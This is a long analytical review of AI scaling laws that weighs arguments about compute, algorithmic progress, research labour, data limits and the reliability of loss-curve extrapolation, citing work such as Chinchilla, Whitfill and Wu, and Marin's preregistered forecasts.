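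Ord thinks better algorithms only lower the constant in front of the scaling law and leave its exponent unchanged, so the next halving of the loss still needs a millionfold increase in effective compute. Better algorithms do make that increase achievable sooner. He cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute, that training compute was growing fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year, which together raise effective compute twelvefold a year. At those rates, a millionfold increase takes about ten years from compute growth alone, or between five and six with the algorithmic gains. To change the exponent, researchers would need a method whose advantage grows with scale.

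In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that the industry had already halved the error once. He said that halving it again would take another millionfold increase in compute, and that by the halving after that it would "probably" be "game over".

The millionfold figure is too firm, however, because the scaling law behind it has no term for irreducible loss, the part that more compute cannot remove. Under the published Chinchilla formula, which has one, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss, but a millionfold increase would cut the reducible part to about an eighth. Nobody knows whether total or reducible loss corresponds better to what a model can do.

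Ord himself gives the best reply to his argument. The scaling laws impressed people like Amodei and Sutskever because there was so much room to spend more. A training run thousands of times larger than any before it could still be within a big company's budget, and a system that could replace more than half of human labour would be worth far more than it cost. Like Altman, Ord allows that financial returns might grow much faster than technical scores. If each model earns enough to pay for the next, a company can keep scaling until it runs short of something money can't quickly buy, such as electricity, chips or training data. Before then, it might build a system that can find better algorithms by itself.

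Ord's argument is about price, and it implies a limit only if those shortages occur before the goal is reached. He continues the argument in *The Scaling Series*, where he also extends it to reinforcement learning. He also finds the inefficiency hopeful, because the human mind doesn't need an internet's worth of text, which suggests that a method with much better returns exists. Anyone who found such a method could immediately run it on the data centres that companies built for the old one.

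### Small models that beat large ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and performance has already weakened. In both *On the Slow Death of Scaling* and an earlier essay, she gives examples of small models outperforming much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5 percent as many parameters.

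In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) examined two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. She compared every model above 13 billion parameters with the best smaller model and found that, over time, more and more of the large ones scored below it. She attributes this to better data, with duplicates and weak material removed, and to training improvements that need little compute, such as teaching a model to follow instructions. These determine how much performance a unit of compute yields. She writes that companies still prefer to train bigger models because doing so is a safer proposal than trying an unproven technique and fits quarterly planning. Sutskever makes the same point about the appeal of scaling to companies.

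But a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. According to AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by two Princeton computer scientists, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, the 8-billion-parameter version took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, somewhat more than the much larger Chinchilla. Long training runs therefore explain part of small models' apparent success. They can't fully explain Hooker's first example unless Falcon 180B was trained on fewer than about 670 billion tokens, the number at which its training compute would equal that of Llama 3 8B.

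Developers also often train small models on the outputs of larger ones. *On the Slow Death of Scaling* lists this technique, called distillation, among those behind recent progress. Distillation makes an ability cheaper to use, but someone has to pay for the large model first, so the small model doesn't show that the ability could have been developed cheaply.

Nearly all of Hooker's comparisons are between a small model built with a newer recipe and a large model built with an older one. They show that recipes improve quickly and that parameter count is a bad guide to quality across generations. To show that scaling no longer helps much, she would need cases in which the *same* recent recipe gains little from more compute. The strongest conclusion her evidence supports is that waiting for better methods can be more cost-effective than buying more hardware today. Hooker (2026) continued to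 make her case in *Gradient-Free Continual Learning*, a talk for her company Adaption Labs, where she argued for competitive smaller models and alternatives to brute-force pre-training, and presented a product that automates model training.

### Trends that ended without warning

In "AI scaling myths", a June 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether a trend is evidence about a range nobody has tested, and call extrapolation "baseless speculation". They argue that lower loss hardly matters to users, who care about new abilities. New abilities have come with scale so far, but no known regularity implies that this will continue.

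Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that no experiment could refute the claim that new abilities emerge as error falls, because its supporters don't say which abilities will emerge or when. An experiment could, however, refute the narrower claim that error falls as a power law of compute. The same objection applies to critics who say that some essential ingredient is missing without saying what models will fail to do.

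Even a reliable trend can end abruptly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite processor clock speeds, which stopped rising in the 2000s, and aircraft speeds, which stopped rising in the 1970s. Neither change could have been predicted from the earlier curve. Both trends ended largely for commercial reasons. Chip makers decided that faster clocks cost too much and did little for overall performance, and aircraft buyers came to value fuel efficiency above speed. The examples therefore bear most directly on whether companies will *want* to continue scaling. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that cost would push developers towards smaller models, but they expected training compute to keep growing for the time being.

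Calling extrapolation from scaling trends "baseless" is too strong, because a regularity that has held over many orders of magnitude is reasonable evidence about the next one, though progressively weaker evidence about those beyond. Narayanan and Kapoor also see "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". The unreliability of trends can't justify that much confidence, because if past scaling is no evidence about the untested range, it is no evidence that further scaling will fail there. They add that AI researchers have been terrible at predicting how far a current approach would go, which is a reason to distrust pessimistic forecasts as well.

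Their confidence has to depend on two further arguments. The first is that high-quality data is running out. YouTube holds 150 billion minutes of video, but they estimate that its usable speech would yield much less text than Llama 3 had already used. The second is that language models may be able to do only the kinds of task that appear in their training data, in which case more data stops helping once it includes every task. They leaned towards this view but said the evidence was incomplete. A strict version of it has since become harder to defend. In his Stanford talk, Altman pointed to an OpenAI model that had disproved a mathematical conjecture people had long failed to resolve.

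By December 2024 the pair were more open to further gains. AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI progress slowing down?* says that "scaling as usual" ended with GPT-4-class models, which had used most of the readily available data. Developers would need new ideas to keep scaling, such as training on video itself instead of transcripts. The pair wrote that nobody could conclude that model scaling was finished until people had tried many such ideas and failed.

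### Altman on a new architecture

In March 2026, Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quoted Altman as saying he would bet there was "another new architecture to find" that would be as big a gain as the transformer was over the LSTM. Marcus called this a retreat from Altman's claim, fourteen months earlier, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

The setting makes that reading doubtful. Altman probably made the remark on 14 February 2026 at TreeHacks, a student programming event at Stanford, apparently in reply to a question about which area of research was undervalued. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that he told second-year students there that they would "graduate into a world with AGI in it", meaning by about 2028. He also suggested using AI to look for the new architecture.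 Someone can think that a large improvement remains to be found and still expect to reach AGI without it.

Altman's comparison with the LSTM doesn't settle whether the improvement is necessary. Branwen thought transformers were better than older recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, mostly because they were more efficient. If Branwen was right, Altman was betting on a very large gain in efficiency. But if LSTMs could never have done what transformers do at any affordable scale, Altman's bet was closer to what Sutskever and LeCun are looking for.

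In the later Stanford talk, Altman said that betting against the scaling of language models "feels quite misguided". He also said that the models still "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks that need good judgement. Sutskever would expect that weakness to persist until somebody finds a better way for models to generalise, while Altman expects more scaling to be worth the money in the meantime.

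## The case that resources and ideas cannot be separated

Altman's two remarks are consistent if new methods help keep the scaling trend going. On a third view of AI progress, models have improved steadily because researchers kept finding better methods, and they found many of those methods because they had the resources to run the experiments. For example, the DeepMind team's advice to train smaller models on more text was an idea, but the team needed more than 400 training runs to establish it.

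Spending may also affect which ideas people look for, since few people would search for an architecture that is useful only on hardware nobody has. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that methods suited to very large models may exist because companies were building them.

### The comparison with Moore's law

The usual precedent is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Engineers had to keep inventing things to sustain this trend, even though it looks like a law of nature on a graph. They replaced aluminium wiring with copper, gave transistors raised fins, and learned to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.

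The inventions also required more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The trend stayed smooth because the industry's research effort grew about as fast as the problems got harder, so someone who saw only the density curve could have concluded that chips improve with time alone.

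AI may also need growing research effort to sustain its pace of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes, from rough estimates, that algorithmic efficiency and the effort spent on improving it have both tripled each year. In the simplest version of its model, if that effort stopped growing, efficiency would rise by the same amount each year instead of tripling. Starting from 1, it would reach about 6.5 after five years, compared with 243 if the tripling continued.

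The comparison fails in at least three ways. The chip industry had more than four decades to increase its research effort 18-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that pace, an 18-fold increase takes about 2.6 to 4.2 years. AI companies will therefore run short of people to hire, or money to pay them, much sooner than chip makers did.

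Transistor density is also a count that means the same thing in every decade, and AI has no equivalent measure of ability. Even for chips, the apparent rate of progress depended on the measure, because density kept growing after clock speeds had stalled. Loss might likewise keep improving after generalisation, in Sutskever's sense, has stalled.

The third difference favours AI. Engineers have long used computers to design chips, but AI systems might eventually do most of the research themselves. The supply of research effort would then depend much less on how many people companies can hire.

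### Substitutes and complements

Economists describe how two inputs work together with a production function. A simple one for AI research is

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is research output, K is compute and L is research effort. Both inputs start at 1, so output also starts at 1. The number ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists often report the elasticity of substitution instead, which is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements.

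| ρ | σ | Output with 10 times the compute | With 100 times the compute | With 10 times the compute and the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | 5.5 | 50.5 | 10 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 10 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 10 |

When ρ is 1, a company can make up for a lack of researchers by buying more chips, but when ρ is −1, no amount of compute can raise output above 2 while research effort stays the same. The formula is symmetrical, so the same limit applies to a company that hires brilliant people without adding compute.

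The last column shows why some people think the two contributions can't be separated. Suppose a laboratory increases both inputs tenfold and its output rises tenfold. If ρ is 1, each input alone would have added 4.5 times the original output, and together they account for the whole gain of 9. If ρ is close to 0, each alone would have multiplied output by 3.2, and the two factors multiply to 10. But if ρ is −1, each alone would have multiplied output by only 1.8. Those two factors multiply to 3.3. The remaining factor of 3 comes from increasing both inputs together, so any rule that assigns it to compute or to ideas is arbitrary.

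A forecaster who knows ρ can still predict what happens when one input slows down. The third position is therefore a claim about a measurable number.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute between compute and researchers. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that wants to keep costs down will use more of whichever input becomes cheaper, as far as the work allows, so the size of the companies' shift toward compute should indicate how easily it can replace researchers.

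Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. In the formula above, ρ would be about 0.61, and ten times the compute would multiply output by about 4.6.

The second estimate accounts for the growing size of AI models. A method that works in a small model may fail in a much larger one, so researchers may need experiments close in size to the best current models. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of such experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. They then estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too.

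The estimates differ because the price of an arithmetic operation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If the price is measured per operation, that share grew as compute became cheaper, as one would expect if compute can substitute for researchers. But if companies were really buying experiments, they spent a growing share on something whose price was rising faster than researchers' pay, which suggests they had no good replacement for it.

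Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, at every company and in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed. When they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, although they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

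Newer work hasn't resolved the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves the resulting bottleneck out of its model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the existing findings inconclusive and proposes that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expected little from either alone but much from both, that would be evidence that researchers and compute are complements.

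### Where the compute goes

Companies' budgets are some evidence that experiments matter. Epoch AI concluded in 2025, from media reports, that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments rather than for training the models it released or running them for users. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) added two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending when they went public.

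| Company and period | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A developer that needed only a scaling law could spend nearly everything on the final run, but these companies spent at least three-quarters of the money on other things. That portion overstates the cost of testing ideas, because it also includes making synthetic training data and training models that were never released. The final runs' share would probably also be larger if measured in arithmetic operations instead of dollars, since experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

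The OpenAI figures also conflict with Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research compute is a third of training compute. In these figures, research compute cost about nine times as much as the final runs. Part of the gap may come from differing definitions, since "training" can include much more than final runs. The error would change their estimates of σ if the true ratio shifted over the decade, but not if the error was constant.

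Companies that follow others should be able to skip some of the exploration. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's share doesn't, so Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

### When compute does the research

The division between K and L is becoming less clear because companies now use AI systems as researchers. Whitfill and Wu's model allows for this by counting research labour as people plus the number of AI copies that the available compute can run. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system built on language models, found algorithmic improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 percent. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

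Advocates of scale could reasonably count this in their favour, because money would then buy ideas as well as chips. For now, the ideas still seem to need growing budgets. The same paper calculates that AI research could keep accelerating without more staff or compute if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score combined from many benchmarks, made research at least 15 percent more productive. It estimates the recent gain at 9 percent per point, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude had quadrupled their productivity. The paper describes the survey figure as probably too high.

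METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined research at Anthropic in October 2026. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that the company's progress in capabilities had doubled within a year, while staff informally claimed a twelvefold increase in productivity. In the production function, twelve times the research effort with fixed compute multiplies output by 6.5 if ρ is 1, by 3.5 if it is close to 0 and by 1.8 if it is −1. The reported doubling is closest to the result for −1, which hints that research effort and compute are complements.

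A doubling is closest to the last case, and O'Shei also argues that faster coding moves the delay to the hardware people use to test ideas. But staff may have overestimated their productivity, and writing code is only part of research. As Globaia points out, METR's estimate is subjective and covers one company, which redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Ideas that were cheap to test

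Some of the most important ideas in AI did not need huge experiments, which counts against the claim that good ideas depend on them. Sutskever gives the examples of AlexNet and the transformer, which both started on very little hardware by today's standards. DeepSeek, which had less compute than its American rivals, developed a more efficient attention mechanism called MLA and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. Epoch AI suggests that scarce compute may even encourage invention, because a company with a vast training run loses more if a risky method fails.

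Small experiments may also be more informative than is often assumed. The smallest models that Lourie and colleagues used for their scaling laws have 4 million parameters, and each trains in under an hour on one graphics processor. Even 256 runs at that size would cost less than $800 at the top of the price range that Denain and Wu use. Lourie and colleagues then used small models to study where in a transformer to put the layers that keep its internal signals at a steady scale, a question researchers had worked on for years. Their results indicated that putting these layers before each block's main computation works better as models grow, which is the arrangement most researchers had already come to prefer.

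The test is encouraging, but the team knew the accepted answer in advance. They also warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate from small models to much larger ones, and that research on training data probably needs different techniques.

Having an idea takes far fewer resources than finding out whether it works at scale, as Sutskever conceded in the case of the transformer. In Whitfill and Wu's model, reliable small experiments multiply the number of useful tests a laboratory can run on a given budget. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-sized one, the laboratory can run a thousand times as many. A fixed multiplier like this doesn't change how far researchers can substitute for experiments, but methods that made small tests steadily more reliable would ease the bottleneck.

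### Whether success narrows the search

The production function treats research effort as a single quantity, but ten thousand people working on one approach explore fewer ideas than the same number working on many. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers published between 1990 and 2025 and argue that success causes research to narrow in this way. They think breakthroughs recombine ideas that the dominant approach has not yet absorbed, so a field that converges on one successful approach uses up the ideas it needs for the next breakthrough. Neural networks, now the dominant approach, were a minority interest for decades.

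To measure attention, they took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculated how unequally papers were spread across the keywords. Their measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 when every keyword gets equal attention and approaches 1 when a few get nearly all of it. It was flat until 2017, when the transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. AI's share of the papers grew from 40 to over 55 percent. Researchers switched between AI, systems and theory 918,862 times, and 53.81 percent of those switches were into AI.

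These figures are good evidence that attention has narrowed. The claim that ideas are running out depends on a much rougher measure. It counts every noun as an idea once the noun appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and stops counting it after three years below that threshold. By this count, each breakthrough raised the number of ideas the field could sustain, but the actual number later fell below the new limit, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer.

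Nouns are a poor proxy, because researchers often describe new methods with old words, such as "attention". The fitted curve also has six parameters, and the cycle from 2012 to 2017 supplies at most six yearly counts, so a close fit is weak evidence. Lu and colleagues consider the years after 2022 too few for a definite conclusion. Their data also complicate the argument, because researchers who moved into AI were joining a field that produced more new ideas and lost fewer than the rest of computer science, and AI's lead grew with each breakthrough.

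The study can't separate the transformer's effect from that of the investment that arrived at the same time. It also covers only published papers, and much of the leading companies' research is private. For the third position, though, investment would be just as worrying a cause. If money draws researchers towards the current recipe, more spending could produce many improvements to the transformer and fewer candidates to replace it. Capabilities could then keep rising smoothly while those improvements lasted, and nobody could tell from the trend that they were about to run out.

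## How far the loss trend can be trusted beyond the data it was fitted to

A trend can look smooth until shortly before it ends, so the most useful evidence comes from forecasts written down before a large training run finished. A few developers have made such forecasts for loss, and the ones they reported were accurate. However, all of these forecasts assumed a fixed training recipe, and developers were once misled for about two years by relying on a curve that fitted its data very well.

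### Forecasts made before the result

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a well-known case of extrapolation. OpenAI fitted a curve with an irreducible loss term to small models trained with the same methods as GPT-4 but at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used the curve to forecast the final loss, without using any partial results. It measured loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data, and reported that the curve predicted the result "with high accuracy".

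OpenAI's ten-thousandfold extrapolation to GPT-4 is very long, but outsiders cannot verify it. The company published no numerical error for the forecast and kept the model's size, data and compute secret. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it made other forecasts that failed.

Will Held and the Marin project, which builds language models in public, made a forecast that is much easier to check, described in the 2026 post *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*. They forecast the final loss of the largest model in their Delphi family, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens with 10^23 FLOP. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's notes published with a smaller model in the family, the team registered the forecast in advance, made it with 300 times less compute than the training run used, and came within 0.2 percent of the actual loss.

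Stating a forecast's error as a percentage of total loss can make the forecast look more accurate than it is, because total loss changes so little. If the loss was about 2, an error of 0.2 percent is 0.004. Loss falls by roughly 0.4 between training runs of 3 × 10^20 and 10^23 FLOP, according to the Chinchilla formula. The forecast was therefore off by about 1 percent of the change it had to predict, which is still very good.

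The forecast may have come so close at 10^23 FLOP partly by luck, and a second run might have landed a little further away. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), which used the Delphi models to study test scores, had three runs with different random seeds at every compute budget except the largest, which had one. Marin has since registered a forecast loss of 2.252 for a different kind of model, which uses only 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters on each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the finished model had a lower loss than forecast, which is good for the model but still a forecasting error.

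These successes depended on training recipes that scale predictably. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* notes that extrapolation typically requires models from one family, with the same architecture and the same kind of training data. Delphi met that condition, and its recipe also included a rule for adjusting the learning rate as runs got longer. OpenAI made predictability a main aim of the GPT-4 project because it could not do much tuning at full size. Predictions from less careful work are less reliable. Lourie and colleagues cite a survey that found many published scaling laws hard to reproduce, and found laws based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer unreliable.

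Ord uses an Epoch AI estimate that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a factor of 300 is roughly four years of growth. But Delphi's largest run used only about a sixth of Chinchilla's compute, so it tested the method in a range that developers had passed by 2022 and does not establish that loss is predictable four years ahead. Of these forecasts, only OpenAI's concerned a model at the frontier of its time.

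### How a good fit gave bad advice

Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their scaling law that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power 0.71. By this rule, a developer with a hundred times the compute should make the model about 26 times larger and train it on only about four times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that size and text should grow equally, which means tenfold each in the same case. By then several companies had trained very large models on too little text. Gopher, for example, was trained on about one token per parameter.

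Developers who followed the earlier, mistaken advice on how to split compute between model size and training data saw their loss fall much as predicted, so they had no reason to suspect that the same money could buy a better model. Loss changes little near the best split, and even Gopher's split raised its loss by only about 0.05. A scaling law doesn't capture the gain from a better recipe, because that gain is outside the data the law was fitted to.

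Hoffmann and colleagues thought the two results differed because Kaplan's team had not matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. They showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best split. Researchers found a fuller explanation in 2024. According to Lourie and colleagues, Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to whether researchers count embeddings as parameters, how long they warm up the learning rate, and whether they tune the settings separately at each scale. Pearce and Song showed that the discrepancy came from small-scale experiments, where such choices have the most effect.

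Kaplan and colleagues' parameter count left out the embeddings, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. In a small model the table can hold most of the parameters, but its share shrinks as the model grows. Suppose the best size rises from 10 million parameters, of which 6 million are embeddings, to 100 million, of which 15 million are embeddings. The whole model has grown tenfold, but without the embeddings it has grown 21-fold, from 4 million to 85 million. A researcher who leaves them out will therefore think the best size increases much faster than it does.

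Warm-up, the opening part of training when the learning rate rises gradually, has a similar effect. A warm-up of fixed length takes up a larger share of a short run than of a long one, so on a small compute budget it favours a smaller model that trains for longer. This makes the best model size look too small at small budgets and exaggerates how fast it grows as budgets increase.

Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters and got a reasonable scaling law from each. This is compatible with the explanation, because loss changes so little around the best model size that a law can predict loss well and still get that size wrong.

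Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their scaling laws could not all hold indefinitely. They recommended increasing training text so slowly as compute grows that, at some scale, their compute law predicts a lower loss than their data law allows for that amount of text. They expected their predictions to break down before that point, which was far beyond the models they had trained. They also warned that small changes in the exponents would move the point a great deal.

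The later advice has held up better. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, reviewed criticisms of that advice and concluded that developers can still rely on it if they want the lowest loss for a given training budget. Many developers now want a model that is cheap to run instead, so they train a smaller model on more tokens. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a dataset of models, lists Llama 3-70B at about 214 tokens per parameter. To forecast the loss of such a model, a law has to work far from the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter as well as at larger scales. This is sometimes possible. For example, researchers have predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, 32 times that ratio, from experiments that used 300 times less compute.

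### Curves that agree on the data and part beyond it

Besiroglu and colleagues' re-fit of the Chinchilla formula shows how much a forecast can change when only the fitting changes. At a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the re-fit raised the predicted loss from 1.81 to 1.89. The re-fit also predicts a slightly higher loss for Chinchilla itself, which accounts for part of the difference. The predicted improvement from the hundredfold increase in compute fell from 0.12 to 0.09.

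According to the re-fit, a developer would need more than 5,000 times Chinchilla's compute, rather than 100 times, to get the full 0.12 improvement in loss. The re-fit has a higher loss floor, which leaves less loss to remove, so each further reduction takes more compute.

The DeepMind team's reported uncertainty did not reveal this. Its formula implied that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.454, with an interval from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500. The fitting program had stopped too early, both on the main fit and each time the team used it to estimate the uncertainty. The published constants also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had used 20 for Chinchilla, based on its two other methods.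 The re-fit gives about 20, so the three methods now agree.

Better fitting software cannot make up for runs that are too much alike. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, examine what happens when researchers train every model at the same ratio k of tokens to parameters, as many do. D is then always kN. If the two exponents are also equal, which is nearly true in practice, the formula becomes

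L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

The runs can reveal the sum in brackets but not how much of it comes from A and how much from B. With k = 20 and α = 0.35, a law with A = 400 and B = 1,000 gives the same loss for every model in the experiment as one with A = 600 and B = 429. For a 70-billion-parameter model, both give a removable loss of 0.120. At Llama 3's ratio of 214, the first law predicts 0.089 and the second 0.107. The first law therefore predicts more than twice as much benefit from the extra text, and no run at a ratio of 20 can show which law is right.

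The accuracy of predictions beyond the data also depends on the choice of formula. *Skaling* (2026) compares Chinchilla's formula with a rival in which the effects of size and data interact, as they did in Kaplan's. When fitted to a full grid of runs, the Chinchilla formula accounted for 99.5 percent of the variation in loss, but its error far outside the grid was about three times its error inside. The rival's error far outside the grid was about the same. When both formulas were fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid, the Chinchilla formula's distant error was four times larger than before and about six times the rival's. But after a further adjustment to both formulas, the Chinchilla version did better than the rival far outside the full grid. The ranking depended on which runs the researchers used and how they fitted the formulas, so a near-perfect fit to the data was not enough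 to show which formula would predict better far beyond it.

Lourie and colleagues found the same weakness in the most careful small experiments. They fitted laws to models of up to 34 million parameters, checked them on models of 67 million and 134 million, and kept models of 268 million for the final test. They tried hundreds of configurations at each size. They also let the learning rate decay during training, which cut the error on the final test by 98 percent. With these precautions, the law extrapolated well to models about eight times larger than those it was fitted to, or about sixty times the compute if the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size.

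The loss trend became unreliable further from the data. The team made several independent fits, each from 128 runs at the same sizes, and the curves agreed near the data but then separated. A very large model's predicted loss is mostly the floor, which is the loss that remains once all the removable loss is gone, and estimates of the floor varied greatly between fits. The models in the runs still had a large removable loss, so the data contain little information about the floor.

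Assumptions about the loss floor can change which design looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared the older and modern placements of the layers that steady a transformer's signals, and the modern one did better at every scale where they trusted the law. The older one appeared to overtake it at untested sizes when they let each placement have its own floor, but not when they required both to share one. They chose the modern placement, partly because the older one was harder to tune, and they advise against choosing a design by extrapolated loss alone.

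Removing the largest runs from a fit is especially harmful to its predictions. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* presents scaling laws for mid-training, a stage after the main pre-training, and lets readers remove the biggest models from the fit. As they do, the predictions for still larger models first get worse and then collapse. The underlying problem is that quite different statistical models can describe the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) applies the term to scaling laws.

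### Why loss might follow a power law

We could choose between these curves if we had a good theory of where the power law comes from and when it must stop. One family of theories starts from the fact that text contains a few very common patterns and many rarer ones. Suppose that the k-th most important pattern adds k^(−1.3) to the loss until the model learns it, and that models learn the most important patterns first. After a model has learned n patterns, the remaining removable loss is about n^(−0.3)/0.3. Learning ten times as many patterns halves this remainder, whatever n is, which gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

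IAIFI, an institute for research on AI and physics, describes a more formal version, in which the power law lies in the covariance of the data, a measure of how strongly its features vary together. The network's nonlinear processing extends the power law to more features, and the loss follows a power law as a result. The theory also implies that model size and data should grow in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues found.

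But such a theory assumes that the importance of patterns in the data follows a power law. If importance starts to fall more slowly after the billionth pattern, the loss curve will bend there, and measuring a model that has learned only the first million won't show this in advance. The theory explains why a straight line is a sensible default, but experiments are needed to find where the trend stops holding.

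The trend line sometimes bends. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the single straight line with several that join smoothly, because many measured curves, including some for simple arithmetic, have shapes that one power law cannot produce. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several resources at once and reports considerably more accurate extrapolations than older formulas. The extended method can also describe cases in which performance gets worse as a resource grows.

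Even so, a flexible formula cannot locate a bend that lies well beyond its data. Imagine that the removable loss falls as C^(−0.15) at first and as C^(−0.05) after a smooth bend at some compute C*:

removable loss = b × C^(−0.15) × (1 + C/C*)^0.1

At a hundredth of C*, the last factor is 1.001, so the removable loss is only 0.1 percent above the straight line, a gap that noise between runs could easily hide. At a hundred times C*, the factor is 1.59, and the removable loss is 59 percent higher than the straight line predicts. A developer whose largest run was at a hundredth of C* would not be able to tell, even from excellent data, that the bend was coming.

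The same uncertainty means that scaling could reduce loss more than the fitted law predicts. A bend could make the loss fall faster, and the fitted floor could be too high. Critics who expect returns to diminish faster than the law predicts need evidence for such a bend, just as advocates need evidence that it won't occur.

### When fresh text runs out

The usual laws also assume that every training token is new, as it was in the DeepMind runs. Developers can keep adding chips, but these laws don't cover what happens when they have to train a model on the same text again.

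A version of Chinchilla with ten thousand times the compute would need 140 trillion tokens, more than nine times as many as Llama 3-70B was trained on. Finding more usable text also becomes harder if most of what remains is duplicated, private or badly written.

If a developer makes a model larger without adding training text, the Chinchilla formula predicts that the loss will keep falling. But real networks can overfit, meaning they learn accidental features of their training text and do worse on new text. Too many passes through the same text can also cause overfitting.

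Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) proposed a correction that gives repeated text a declining value. In the notation of Caballero and colleagues it looks complicated, but the part about data amounts to

effective tokens = U × [1 + r(1 − e^(−R/r))]

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of extra passes, and r is a constant that researchers have to fit. With no extra passes, the formula reduces to the ordinary law. To see how it behaves, take r = 10, a value chosen only for illustration. Four passes then count as 3.6 times the original text, which is nearly as good as fresh text. Forty passes count as 10.8 times, and no number of passes can count as more than 11.

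With that value, a developer with 15 trillion distinct tokens could match the result of training on 140 trillion by going through them about 19 times. But the model would process about 280 trillion tokens, so training would take twice as much compute as it would with fresh text. A shortage of data can therefore increase the compute needed at first, and become a hard limit only later, as extra passes stop improving the model.

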